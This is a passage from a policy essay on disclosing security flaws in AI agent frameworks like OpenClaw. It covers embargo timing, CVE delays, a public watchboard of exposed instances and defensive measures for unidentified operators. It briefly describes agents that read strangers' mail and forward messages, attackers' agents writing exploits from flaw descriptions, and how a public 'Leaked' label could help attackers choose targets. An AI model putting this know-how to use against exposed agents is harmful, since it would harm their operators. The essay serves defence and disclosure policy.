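The duplicate reports are a good reason to shorten embargoes, at least for software that is heavily searched for flaws, such as Linux. Holt's doubt about small projects still stands, and it probably applies more to small agent frameworks than to OpenClaw. But Madhavapeddy's experience is a reason not to discuss a flaw in public before it is fixed. It also weakens the case for the kernel's compromise, because an attacker's agent could build the missing demonstration from the description. For most frameworks, the safest course is probably to prepare and test the fix privately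 within days, then publish the fix and the warning together.

Some maintainers leave out the warning. Tarreau removes unneeded details from the notes that accompany a fix, then releases it. Perez (2026), who works on Debian, a version of Linux, replied that this also hides security fixes from the people who package other projects' software for users. An operator deciding whether an update can wait is even less likely to notice one. Greg KH expected the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to solve this from the end of 2027 because all projects would have to report their security fixes. But the Act's exemption for non-commercial volunteers may cover many agent frameworks.

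Even an openly announced fix can reach scanners late. Willison also quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. Craig-Wood says rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and over 40 in a single month of 2026. GitHub used to assign a CVE identifier in two to three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes before they have one. Attackers can then study the fix for most of a month before an operator whose scanner depends on CVE hears about it.

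### The public list of OpenClaw instances

Security companies mostly published totals of exposed OpenClaw instances, but a website called the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard listed each instance. *250,000 AI Agent Instances Exposed on the Internet*, a personal blog post by ngloverr, reports that the site had more than 250,000 entries in March 2026. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, by fanweixiao, gives a later total of 605,904, with 345,097 in China and 151,562 in the United States. Other scans had found tens of thousands, so the list may include many instances that no longer exist. The site's stated purpose is defensive, but the accompanying text also promotes Vivgrid, a commercial service for running agents securely.

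Each entry recorded whether the instance required a login and whether it appeared to have leaked credentials. ClawKit, a website about OpenClaw, says that entries showed the live IP address and port, but AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* says that the site masked them. Masking would have kept attackers from going straight to a machine, but it would also have left owners unsure which entry was theirs.

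The best sign that the list was useful to owners is ClawHub's *Exposure Sentinel*, an OpenClaw add-on that searches all 3,357 pages of the list for an IP address. It helps only people who already know about the list. Nobody seems to have counted how many owners secured an instance after finding it there. The rise in the total doesn't prove that owners ignored the list, because OpenClaw was spreading quickly at the time.

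The evidence about attackers is no better. ClawKit says the list does their scanning for them, which is plausible, but attackers were already scanning for themselves. Pillar Security's *Caught in the Wild* records real attacks on exposed instances, but nothing connects them to the list. The list probably gave attackers a way to sort their targets, since the "Leaked" label pointed to the instances most worth attacking.

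Operators need to know only about their own machines. A safer site could let an operator run a short command on the server, and the site would report only on the address that sent the request, so strangers could not browse other people's entries. The operator would still have to hear about the site and decide to check.

### Protecting operators without finding them

Several measures can protect an unidentified operator. The consent each one requires depends on how much others must interfere with the operator's machine.

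| Measure | Who acts | Consent needed | Would it help the email agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Framework maintainer | Agreement at installation, with a way to opt out | Only if the fault is in the framework |
| Warnings inside the software | Framework maintainer | Agreement to download notices; none to check settings on the operator's own machine | Yes, if the software checks for unsafe settings |
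| Safer defaults | Framework maintainer | None for new installations; the operator's agreement before changing existing ones | Only if the unsafe setting was the default |
| Blocking | Hosting company | Permission in the customer's contract | Very little |

Automatic updates are the best answer to the speed that Madhavapeddy describes, because they reach even an agent that its operator has forgotten. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that he wants projects to patch and release faster, but a quick release does little for an operator who installs it months later.

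In return, the operator has to trust the maintainers a great deal. Someone who stole the maintainers' update-signing key could take over every agent at once, and even a legitimate update can break something. Maintainers can reduce the risk of breakage by separating security fixes from new features. Another participant in the embargo discussion wondered whether projects would abandon releases and have everyone run the newest development code. Tarreau answered that this would cause more problems than it solved. A separate stable version lets developers take risks without passing them on to users. An automatic updater for agents should follow the stable version and require the operator's approval before changing what an agent may do.

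A warning inside the software can also cover unsafe settings. The framework can detect whether the agent reads mail from strangers and can forward messages without approval, and warn the operator about that combination without sending any information to the maintainers. The email agent's operator could then learn of the problem before anyone outside found it. The warning should go where the agent cannot read it. If the operator doesn't respond, the framework could suspend forwarding, but only if the operator has agreed to this beforehand, because somebody may depend on the forwarded mail.

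Safer defaults protect people who never look at the settings, but they are less effective if they are easy to change. Censys reports that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, and that its documentation recommends reaching it from elsewhere through an SSH tunnel, which encrypts the connection. Many operators exposed their instances anyway, which Cruz calls "remarkably easy". The framework could refuse outside connections until the operator sets a strong token. The maintainers should announce this change before applying it to existing installations, or some operators will be locked out of their own agents.

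A hosting company can block OpenClaw's usual port for all its customers without finding out which ones run it. Many internet providers already block port 25 on home connections because spammers use it to send mail. Few customers read the contract that permits such a block, so the company should announce it and let them reopen the port. The block would miss the many instances on the standard web ports, which a hosting company cannot close without taking its customers' websites offline.
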